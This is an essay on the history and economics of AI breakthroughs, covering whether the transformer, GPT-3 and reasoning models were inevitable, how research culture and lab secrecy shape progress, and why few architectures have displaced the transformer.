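DeepSeek had begun this work before it could have seen o1. In February 2024 its researchers published the same training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, and used it to raise a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

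The discoveries were still not fully independent. Everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning could produce a large improvement, which is often the most valuable thing to know when deciding what to work on. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on text from OpenAI's models, though OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken longer to invest heavily in an approach that had gained it five points. The four months between o1 and its successors are therefore a good measure of how quickly rivals can catch up after an announcement, but probably an underestimate of how long they would have taken without one.

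### Retracing the path to the transformer

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has made the most detailed attempt to show that the transformer could be reached by ordinary steps. *You Could've Invented Transformers* is an outline for a tutorial in which each step fixes a problem left by the one before:

1. Start by counting which words tend to follow short sequences of words. Most sequences are too rare to count, so represent each word as a vector, which lets similar words share what the program has learned.
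2. Train a small neural network to predict the next word from a fixed window of such vectors. The window is too short, so slide the same pattern detector along a longer text, as a convolutional network does.
3. Distant words still influence each other only through many layers, so let every position mix with every other, using fixed weights.
4. Fixed weights can't adapt to the sentence, so compute them from the words themselves, at first only within a small neighbourhood.
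5. Extend this to the whole text and set the weights by how relevant each pair of words is. This is self-attention.
6. Add information about word order and use several attention heads instead of one.

Most of these steps look natural once someone has listed them, but Gwern calls the sequence an "imaginary history" for teaching and writes that the real transformer came from a huge amount of trial and error. He describes the move to self-attention in the fifth step as the trickiest, because it isn't obvious how to get there from the fourth.

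Another problem is that the third and fourth steps draw on work published after the transformer. Gwern's example for the third step is MLP-Mixer, which Google researchers published in 2021, and the fourth uses dynamic convolutions, which Facebook researchers published in 2019. Both groups knew about the transformer and were asking how much of its performance they could get without attention. A researcher in 2016 would have had to invent these intermediate steps as well, without knowing that they led anywhere. Any path also looks more obvious once the dead ends are gone. In 2016, people were improving many network designs that nobody uses now, and each of those had a sensible next step too.

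The outline is therefore decent evidence that the transformer did not require a mysterious leap, since each part has an understandable purpose, but it doesn't show how soon someone would have combined the parts. Bahdanau's "nearly obvious" calls for the same caution, because he wrote it ten years after his discovery.

### How long a replacement would have taken

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that genius and inevitability are compatible. He thought other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them to do it. His best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. A total of 30 other scientists, some eminent and some not, had independently made at least 32 of the same discoveries as Kelvin.

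Merton also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified very well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If only one or two groups work on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval."

A discovery can be nearly inevitable or depend heavily on a few people, according to how many capable competitors they have. As a simple model, suppose five groups are working on a problem and each has a 10% chance per year of solving it. The average wait for a solution is about two years, and removing one group lengthens it to 2.5. If instead one exceptional group has a 40% chance and everyone else together has 10%, the average wait is also about two years, but removing the exceptional group lengthens it to about 10.

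Attention was close to the case with many competitors, because three groups published it within two months. Residual connections and reasoning models had at least two groups each, and losing one would probably have delayed the field by between a few months and two years. For the transformer, the evidence is mixed. Google and Facebook both wanted translation networks that ran in parallel, and several groups already used self-attention. But only one group is known to have tried to build a translation system from attention alone, and it included people with unusual skill at making such systems work. Without that group, a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. The delay could have been longer if another design had served translation well enough, because few people in 2017 were looking for a general-purpose architecture.

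Even with a delay of that length and a different set of inventors, language models might have looked much the same by the mid-2020s, though perhaps a year or two less advanced. At the growth rate that Barnett reports, the largest training runs would have used about 20 times as much compute two years later. The transformer's advantage would then have been easier to demonstrate, and other laboratories would have had more reason to adopt it quickly. Li and colleagues likewise think that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, but not whether they do.

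## What research culture changes

Research culture can affect breakthroughs by giving researchers the freedom to try ideas that no manager asked for, and by giving a laboratory the conviction to spend heavily on an idea before anyone knows whether it works. The transformer is mostly a test of freedom, since a small group developed it on equipment that others could buy. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 at a cost of millions of dollars, is a better test of conviction. Freedom and conviction can conflict, because a laboratory that commits most of its chips to one idea has fewer left for other experiments.

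### An inventor's case for freedom

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, has said more than the others about how managers treated the project. In an October 2025 talk in San Francisco, reported by VentureBeat, he called it "very organic, bottom up" and said it grew out of lunch conversations and notes on office whiteboards. Management did not push the group towards a particular project or expect a certain number of papers. The group still worked very hard, so the pressure seems to have come from its own members.

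Jones thinks those conditions have largely disappeared. Because investors want returns and it is hard to stand out in a crowded field, researchers choose safe projects and rush their papers. He said that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are working on something very similar. He doubts that highly paid recruits feel free to try wild ideas when they have to prove their worth. He compared today's work on transformers to the work done before 2017, when people kept refining recurrent networks that were about to become obsolete.

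If he is right about the duplication, the field could give up some of it with little loss. Suppose four groups are pursuing the same idea and each has an even chance of success within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. Moving one group to a new idea lowers that chance to 88% but lets the field explore something else. No single company has much reason to make that move, though, because it would give up its own chance of succeeding first while sharing the benefit of exploration with its rivals.

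But Jones was describing an impression, and he gave no count of how many people work on alternatives to the transformer now or did in 2016. The field has grown so much that a smaller share of it could still be more people. He also has a stake in the argument, because he co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that attracts staff by offering them freedom. His example of what freedom can achieve is Sakana's "continuous thought machine", a network that borrows synchronisation from the brain. He gave the employee who proposed it a week to explore it, and the result earned a spotlight at the NeurIPS conference. That is a respectable outcome for a risky idea, but the network hasn't displaced the transformer.

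A laboratory that keeps improving transformers can argue that the work is still worthwhile. Jones partly agrees. He said that there is still important work to do on current technology, and that people would search harder for a replacement if that technology worked less well.

### Funders that tolerate failure

The best-known evidence that freedom leads to discoveries comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by two American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for three to five years, expects preliminary results beforehand, and rarely forgives failure when grants come up for renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, chooses people and lets them change direction. It typically appoints them for five years and renews the appointment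 at least once. Investigators see the first review as lenient, and those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years and later shared a Nobel prize for it. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed. The story also fits the talent explanation, because Capecchi took the risk despite his incentives. Azoulay and colleagues asked whether better incentives would lead more scientists to take such risks.

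They could not simply compare the two groups, because HHMI picks people it expects to do well. They compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still had to raise money elsewhere, mainly from the NIH. They estimated each person's probability p of an HHMI appointment from career age, gender, type of laboratory, earlier funding and earlier successful papers. One way to make the groups comparable is to weight each prize winner by p/(1 − p). A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment then has a weight of 1, and one with a 5% chance has a weight of about 0.05.

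Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates are that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. It also raised by 35% the number of "flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. They take the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the investigators took bigger risks.

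The 35% rise in flops is weaker evidence of bolder research than it seems, because if total output rose by 39%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The share of papers in the top 1%, however, rose by about 40%. Bolder research could explain that, but so could better research, more money or the prestige of an HHMI appointment. The investigators did change their topics more than the prize winners did, which supports bolder research as the explanation.

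The 96% effect may also be too large. Before their appointments, the future HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners, and over their whole careers the ratio was only somewhat higher, at 2.65. A simpler comparison in the same paper gives an effect of 43%. Weighting can correct only for what is in the data, but the HHMI jury also judged candidates' plans in depth and may have recognised people who were about to do something new with or without HHMI's support. Azoulay and colleagues call their assumptions "admittedly strong", and they had no information about the runners-up, who would have made a better comparison group.

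Freedom also came with generous budgets, so the study can't easily separate their effects. The NIH also tried funding people instead of projects, through its Director's Pioneer Award. An evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 found that they produced more highly cited papers than matched scientists on ordinary grants. But the same money spent on ordinary grants would have bought about twice as many papers, so whether the award was good value depends on how many ordinary papers an exceptional one is worth.

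Theory offers a good reason why funders don't all copy HHMI. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) points out that a funder cannot see how hard a scientist worked or how risky a project was, so a failure may reflect either a bold attempt or very little effort. Protecting everyone who fails also protects those who did little work, while rewarding only results leads scientists to choose safe projects. HHMI reduces this problem by choosing people with excellent records, so its results may not carry over to an average laboratory.

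Azoulay told MIT News that researchers must believe "that short-term failure will not be punished." Few AI companies can credibly promise that when a rival may release a better model next month. But his evidence comes from university biologists in the 1990s, whose work depended more on laboratories than on thousands of chips. Freedom probably helps proven scientists do more original work, but the size of the effect is unknown, especially in AI.

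### The dispute over small teams

Small teams may also be freer than large ones to try odd ideas, since fewer people have to agree first. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and concluded that small teams open up new directions, while large teams develop existing ones.

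Their measure, the disruption index, uses later citations. Let a be the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

A value near 1 means that people almost always cite the paper instead of the work it was based on, and −1 means that they always cite it alongside that work. If a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, then D = 0.4.

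In a 2017 version of the study, Wu and colleagues reported that a solo author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of the relationship between team size and disruption remained when they compared papers by the same scientist working in teams of different sizes, so the pattern doesn't come only from different kinds of scientists choosing different teams.

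However, the index has a serious weakness. A longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite one of the references. In the example above, a longer list might move two of the six works in a to b and add ten to c. The index would fall from 0.4 to 0, although the paper's contribution is the same. Large teams tend to cite more references, so the index is biased against them.

Researchers still disagree about how much team size matters. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) controls for changes in citation practice and finds that disruption rises slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that small teams remain more disruptive after controls for the length of reference lists. They added that counting citations for only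 five years, as their critics had done, can reverse the result, because small teams' best work often takes a decade or more to win recognition. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) disputes this using about 60 million papers. Small teams at first appear more disruptive in that analysis, but large teams are more disruptive once teams of different sizes have equally long reference lists.

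A separate preprint by Zheng and Hou, summarised in *Small teams disrupt?* (2026), suggests that how collaborators are connected matters, not how many there are. Because the direction of the basic relationship is in doubt, team size is not a reliable explanation for breakthroughs in AI. Wu and colleagues also found an exception in fields such as computing, where their journal data have the same gap as those of Li and colleagues.

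They also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, perhaps because the small teams had to write cautious proposals and stick to them. This may suggest that freedom matters more than size, but the papers appeared between 2008 and 2012, and the data end in 2014. If small teams' work needs a decade to win recognition, two to six years is too short to judge.

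Evans drew a practical lesson that doesn't depend on the index. He told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely unconnected efforts, most of which will fail. This resembles Jones's argument about three or four groups doing the same thing. The approach works for experiments as cheap as the transformer's, but some ideas need one very large trial, so someone has to choose which ideas to try.

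### GPT-3 and the argument about belief

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. The model was trained only to predict text, but it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Google had seemed better placed to build it. Google had invented the transformer, employed many of the field's best-known researchers, and owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that then worked separately from Google's own AI group, Google Brain. OpenAI was smaller and had changed its legal structure so it could raise money from investors.

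Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that OpenAI's rivals had the resources to scale up their models but didn't believe in the hypothesis, which holds that a simple, general network becomes steadily more intelligent as it grows, without a new design for each ability. In his view, OpenAI's leaders believed this, while Google Brain was too concerned with practical uses and DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, modeled on the brain. He cited an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3, roughly the yearly cost of a handful of machine-learning researchers.

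The compute figures support him. By the estimates he quotes, GPT-3 took about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had trained by 2017, so DeepMind could have afforded a run of this size. The full programme would have cost more than the final run. If the final run made up 10% to 23% of research and development compute, as at the companies whose accounts Denain and Wu examined, the programme would have cost about $20 million to $50 million, which is still a modest sum for Google.

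In an online discussion in August 2020, Gwern turned the argument into a rule. A group will try to scale up an idea only if

resources × fanaticism > a threshold

A reader pointed out that he had written the inequality backwards, but his meaning was clear. The richer an organisation is, the less faith it needs to make the attempt. Using AlexNet as his example, he argued that large companies could have paid for such a network years earlier, but nobody tried until the computing cost about $1,000 and a determined student could do it.

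Under this rule, conviction and compute can partly substitute for each other. If computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, as Barnett reports, a group with half the conviction and the same budget reaches the threshold about 2.6 years later. Conviction would then determine who makes an advance and shift its date by a few years, but falling prices would ensure that someone makes it eventually. Sutskever's guess about how deep learning would have developed without its pioneers is similar.

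AlexNet also shows that the rule leaves out data. If the price of computing halved every two years, a machine that cost $1,500 in 2012 would have cost about $48,000 in 2002, which many companies could have afforded. But ImageNet didn't exist until 2009, so even a determined researcher with $48,000 in 2002 would probably have failed for lack of data.

A larger problem is that nobody can measure fanaticism separately from its results. People judge whether a company believed enough by whether it acted. To test the rule, somebody would have to record what laboratories believe before the outcome is known, and include those whose strong beliefs turn out to be wrong.

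### Doubt, products and other ambitions

One alternative explanation is that doubt was reasonable. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities in numbers, and he had himself thought, from the performance of earlier large models, that the benefits of size were beginning to level off. If someone so sympathetic to scaling expected that, other people's caution doesn't prove that they were narrow-minded. Another participant in the 2020 discussion wrote that it is hard to be fanatical "when you don't have results."

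In January 2020, Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published curves showing that a language model's loss fell smoothly as compute grew, so OpenAI needed less faith to train GPT-3 than it would have without them. But rivals could see this evidence too. The Kaplan paper was public months before GPT-3, and Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar regularities in 2017. The curves also predicted only the loss, and nobody could say which abilities a lower loss would bring, so rivals who read them still had to decide whether the improvement was worth millions of dollars.

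Google's priorities also explain some of the difference, since it did build large language models. In 2019 it published T5, which had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. Weeks after GPT-3 appeared, it described GShard, a mixture-of-experts translation system with 600 billion parameters. Gwern thought Google pursued models like GShard mainly because it could use them in Google Translate. If so, Google was willing to build an enormous model when it could see the product, but had no reason to spend money on a general model with no obvious customer.

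DeepMind, by contrast, had little need for products. Jonathan Godwin, a former employee, says in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023) that the laboratory clearly had the technical ability and resources to build it, and he blames its academic culture for the fact that it didn't. DeepMind preferred problems with a clear endpoint, such as beating the best Go players or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew how long it would have to train before the result counted as a success. Academic reviewers also tended to dismiss such work as "just engineering", so researchers who built their careers on prestigious papers had little reason to choose it. Godwin adds that few people on the GPT-3 author list had a traditional elite background in academic machine learning.

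His explanation is more useful than blaming a general lack of belief, because it identifies a habit that outsiders could look for in other laboratories. It also shows that freedom isn't enough, since people who can choose their own projects often choose what their profession rewards, and in 2019 that was new algorithms more than larger models. Godwin adds that many people thought OpenAI lacked focus at the time, so it had something to prove, whereas DeepMind already had AlphaGo.

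DeepMind was also ambitious. In November 2020 its AlphaFold program predicted protein structures far more accurately than any rival, and two DeepMind researchers later won a share of a Nobel prize for the work. The same culture that made GPT-3 unattractive to DeepMind may have made AlphaFold possible. If so, culture determined which breakthrough each laboratory made, and it would be unfair to say that only OpenAI had conviction.

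OpenAI's choice looks better in hindsight than it could have in 2019. Gwern wrote his essay after GPT-3 had succeeded, and he named a few people who had been right all along. One of them was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. His belief does not seem to have been enough to make DeepMind place the bet, so a belief matters when the people who allocate the chips act on it. People who believed just as strongly in methods that failed are much harder to find, because few essays describe them.

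OpenAI's conviction seems to have gained it a lead of a year or two. In October 2020 Gwern noted that no ordinary language model from another organisation had come near GPT-3's size. Fortune (2021) reported in December 2021 that DeepMind had built Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and was more accurate than existing models on many tasks. The announcements were about 19 months apart, but the gap between the models was shorter, because DeepMind must have finished training Gopher before it published.

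By then the rivals also knew that the approach worked. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Without GPT-3, DeepMind and Google might have waited longer. It is unclear how much longer, but such a run was getting cheaper every year, and both companies already had large language models or the means to build them.

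### Who had the ideas and who scaled them

The company that had most of the ideas behind large language models was not the first to scale them up. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) identified 26 innovations in language models that came at least partly from industry. They then checked which ones appeared in the ten largest publicly documented models as of June 2023.

| Company | Innovations | Adoptions in the ten models | Adoptions per innovation |
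|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google had more ideas than the others, but the last column, which divides the second number by the first, shows that its ideas were not individually more popular. Even the combination that defines the GPT models, a decoder-only transformer that learns by predicting text, is listed under Google. Cottier and colleagues trace it to a 2018 paper about generating Wikipedia articles by Noam Shazeer, Łukasz Kaiser and others. OpenAI therefore made its bet with a design published by Google, which it was about to overtake.

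Google's laboratories led in the size of training runs for much of the 2010s, but by 2023 OpenAI held the record with GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times Google's largest known run. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, helped make this possible, so the lead reflects a wealthy backer as well as OpenAI's own conviction.

The list of sources behind these counts makes them harder to treat as evidence for Google's culture. Shazeer was an author of the papers behind nine of Google's fourteen innovations. Three of the nine come from the transformer paper alone, because the list counts the architecture, its encoder-decoder form and its method of marking positions separately. Even so, one person was involved in a remarkable share of the company's record. Someone who favours talent could argue that Google's advantage was mostly Shazeer and his collaborators, though the record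 could also reflect a culture that let him work on so many different things, often with different colleagues.

Cottier and colleagues warn that their choices of innovations and models are "somewhat arbitrary". They count the discovery that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its input as an innovation by OpenAI, and without it OpenAI would rank below Meta. Google would probably still rank first if they had chosen differently, because its lead is large. They also leave out ideas that came only from universities, such as Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights during training, so the study provides little evidence about whether companies are better than universities at producing ideas.

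### What changes when laboratories publish less

Cottier and colleagues had to exclude three of the most important models of 2023, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, because their developers had not disclosed enough about them. Secrecy has since spread to research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1.

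If Google had followed such a policy in 2017, OpenAI would have had to learn about the transformer from departing employees or invent something similar. A delay of one to three years, the earlier guess for a world without Google's group, might then have applied to every laboratory except Google. Google would have had longer to exploit its invention, though its slowness with language models suggests it might not have used the time. Because Google did publish, OpenAI, which had the conviction to pursue the idea, could use it even though it came from a company where researchers had more freedom than urgency.

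Secrecy makes a laboratory's own culture more important. When laboratories publish their findings, the field needs only one that explores new ideas and one that scales them. When they stop publishing, each has to do both, or hire people who know what its rivals found. The search also takes more compute, because several companies may unknowingly run the same failed experiment. Employees who change jobs reduce these problems by taking what they know with them, and all but one of the transformer's inventors had left Google by 2022.

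Jones wants laboratories to explore more and share what they find, even if they lose a competitive advantage by doing so. The effect on individual researchers is less clear than he suggests. Part of the pressure he describes comes from fear that another group will publish first. A researcher whose employer doesn't publish has less reason to rush a paper, but gets less credit outside the company for an idea its managers decide not to pursue.

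That may be one reason some prominent researchers leave. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and now argues that the field needs new ideas more than larger versions of old ones. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on his belief that language models are not the way to human-level intelligence. Their departures show that people with strong research convictions can find a large laboratory confining. But they are weak evidence of how much freedom remains there, because researchers who are content with their projects have no reason to leave or speak publicly about it. Those who have left also need investors, and claiming that the big laboratories are missing something helps them raise money.

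## Why major new architectures are rare

Nothing has replaced the transformer outright in the nine years since its publication. Researchers who want new ideas, such as Sutskever and LeCun, can cite this in their favor, but it would also be true if much better architectures were scarce, however hard laboratories looked. Several groups have searched widely enough to provide some evidence on whether they are scarce.

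### Ten thousand recurrent networks

Two years before the transformer, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever asked whether anything much better than the LSTM existed (*An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, 2015). The LSTM controls its memory with several learned gates, and it was unclear whether it needed all of them. A similar but simpler design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), had appeared in 2014.

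Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs found so far, starting with only the LSTM and the GRU. It repeatedly picked a design, made a few random changes, such as swapping an addition for a multiplication, and tested the result. A candidate first had to read five symbols and repeat them, which eliminated nine in ten. The rest attempted arithmetic, artificial computer markup and ordinary English text. The program scored each design by its worst task:

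score = lowest value, over the three tasks, of (design's best accuracy ÷ GRU's best accuracy)

A design therefore couldn't make up for failing at one task by excelling at another. The group tested about 10,000 designs and 230,000 combinations of design and training settings.

The best new design closely resembled the GRU. It raised accuracy on arithmetic from 89.6% to 92.1% and on markup from 46.0% to 47.5%, but it was no better at predicting English words. In larger language models trained with a standard safeguard against memorisation, the LSTM performed clearly better than both. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 81, compared with 92 for the GRU and 95 for the new design. The most useful result of the 230,000 tests was a small adjustment to one of the LSTM's gates, which lowered its perplexity to 80. Other researchers had already recommended that adjustment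 in 2000.

Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that if much better architectures existed, they were "not trivial to find". Their search could not have found the one that did exist, because every mutation changed only what a recurrent network computes in a single step from its previous state and the current input. No series of such changes would have let a word draw directly on all the others, although attention had been introduced a year earlier. The group acknowledged that the architectures it found were similar to the ones they were derived from, and that a search long enough to find more varied designs would have required too much computation. The result is good evidence that small changes to the LSTM could bring little improvement, but almost no evidence about very different designs.

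### Most published improvements don't hold up

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, usually with experiments in which the change helps. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the same software. They compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings fixed and either the number of parameters or the number of operations roughly constant. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and, with separate training, English-to-German translation.

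| Version | What changes | Loss | German score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing | 1.838 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | Function inside the small network after attention | 1.789 | 27.02 | 3.53 |
| RMS normalisation | Method of keeping values in a stable range | 1.821 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of experts | Many small networks, only some used for each token | 1.785 | 26.94 | 3.20 |
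| Evolved Transformer | Layout found by an automated search in 2019 | 1.863 | 26.58 | 3.09 |
| Dynamic convolution | Convolution instead of attention | 2.047 | 17.03 | 2.65 |

Most changes did not help. Those that did were mostly minor, increased the number of parameters or the computing time, or had been developed in the same software the group used for its tests. The group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the implementations were correct. It also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the group's first attempt, and neither matched the standard transformer.

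Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without special tuning. That is a reasonable demand for small improvements, but it favours the standard transformer, because researchers had spent years finding settings that suit it and a very different design might need different settings.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and measured each one's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no detectable difference. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 62%, so the group applied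 a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed it. The larger raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and the other failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

Their results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. Seven of the promising changes trained successfully at that size, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The group trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could make all seven look better than they are. But its three runs of the smaller standard model differed by only 0.4 points, so at least some of the gains are probably real. Small improvements to the transformer exist, but neither study found anything comparable to the step from the LSTM to the transformer.

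### Searches run by language models

Automated searches used to choose among options that people had listed in advance, but language models can now write the code for a new design. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models proposed designs, wrote and debugged the code, analysed the results and used them in the next proposal. The system worked on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, starting from an existing design called DeltaNet.

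ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them passed its tests against DeltaNet. The researchers trained about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and called 105 of them state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed architecture. The weakest of the five scored below Mamba2.

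The paper was first titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it by that title. A gain of one percentage point doesn't justify the comparison to AlphaGo. The main results also don't include a standard transformer. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Given the same machine time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and closed some of the gap.

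Xu and colleagues report that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and they conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But they counted designs that passed a fixed and fairly low bar, and many were variations on the same idea. When they asked a language model where the ideas in each design came from, it classified about 10% of the ideas as original overall, and only 6.6% in the best 105 designs. The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a result usually means that the model has access to the words it is supposed to predict. This precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real breakthrough that reduced the loss by that much.

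Xu and colleagues did the repeat runs themselves. Two shorter searches with a different language model progressed at nearly the same pace, which suggests that the process is repeatable. A test of the designs by another group, against well-tuned transformers given equal machine time, would provide better evidence of their quality.

### Scarcity, difficulty, lock-in and neglect

The simplest explanation for these results is that few large gains exist. If so, groups that start from different designs and use different chips should keep arriving at the same few architectures, and searches among designs very unlike the transformer should find nothing better. Nobody has done such searches on a large scale. Leading models do resemble one another, but their developers read each other's papers, so the resemblance could come from copying.

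Large gains may also exist but take more and more work to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this in other industries with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so growth per researcher has fallen by an average of 6.8% a year. Across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

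The measure treats a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips became about 32 million times denser over this period, so it isn't surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. They also suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so quickly.

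The same ratio would be hard to interpret for AI. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every eight months while the number of researchers rose tenfold, research productivity would fall by 90%. Some of that decline might only mean that more people were working on the same problems. The ratio also averages over hundreds of small improvements, so it could fall steadily while foundational advances arrived as often as before. A better test would track how many people and how much compute are needed for gains of a fixed size.

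Lock-in is a third possibility. Chips, software and expertise have all adapted to the transformer, so a better design can still lose, as the hardware lottery hypothesis predicts. Gwern notes that engineers can optimise the plain transformer heavily for existing hardware, which removes some of the reason to replace it. Some of the successful changes in Narang and colleagues' tests had been developed in the same software they used for testing, which suggests a similar effect on a smaller scale. To test for lock-in, someone would have to give a rejected design years of tuning and good software and see whether it caught up.

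Finally, laboratories may not be looking in the right places, as Jones complains. Gwern's bibliography lists dozens of attempts to make attention use less compute, and in mid-2023 he concluded that none had replaced standard transformers in more than a few niches. Most of these attempts kept the rest of the transformer, and the large automated searches also stayed close to existing designs. Neglect of unusual designs would be a convincing explanation if laboratories that spent more on them found more large gains per dollar, but laboratories don't publish budgets in enough detail to check.

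### Beating a tuned incumbent

A company that already trains transformers well needs a strong reason to switch. A new design might need 20% fewer operations but, for lack of good software, perform them at only 60% of the transformer's speed. It would then take about 1.33 times as much machine time (0.8/0.6). Engineers would have to raise its speed above 80% of the transformer's before it saved any money, and do this work before knowing whether the design works well in large models.

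Small trials can't settle whether a new design will work in a much larger model. Zhao and colleagues tested attention residuals, which let each layer choose how much to draw on earlier layers instead of adding up their outputs equally. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 3 billion. Yet Moonshot AI used attention residuals in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the company reports small but consistent improvements for about 4% more training cost. Zhao and colleagues also tested hyper-connections, another way to link layers. These lowered accuracy in their smaller models and failed to train in their larger one, but DeepSeek uses a modified form in its V4 model.

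Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some changes may help only at scales they couldn't reach. They also used simplified versions of both techniques and didn't tune the training for either, so scale may not explain the difference. Researchers who saw only these tests would probably have dropped both techniques.

Kimi K3 went further, and it shows that lock-in makes a different design harder to build but does not prevent it. Moonshot AI had tried most of the design a year earlier in a model with 48 billion parameters, about a fifty-eighth of K3's size. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the new low-level chip programs and the methods of dividing work among chips that made the new attention mechanism fast enough to train at full size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) adds that the company was still working with hosting companies and software maintainers before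 it released the weights.

Culture and compute are hard to separate because testing a new architecture takes a large trial. Suppose a full trial uses 5% of a laboratory's yearly compute, and success would save 50%. Managers who think the chance of success is 1 in 20 expect to save 2.5% and should refuse, while managers who think it is 1 in 5 expect to save 10% and should go ahead. But if the sceptical managers had ten times as much compute, the same trial would use only 0.5% of it, and they should run it too. An outsider who sees a laboratory take the risk can't tell whether its managers were unusually hopeful or just had more compute. In practice, a laboratory with larger models also needs larger trials, so extra compute helps less than in this example.

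### What has changed since 2017

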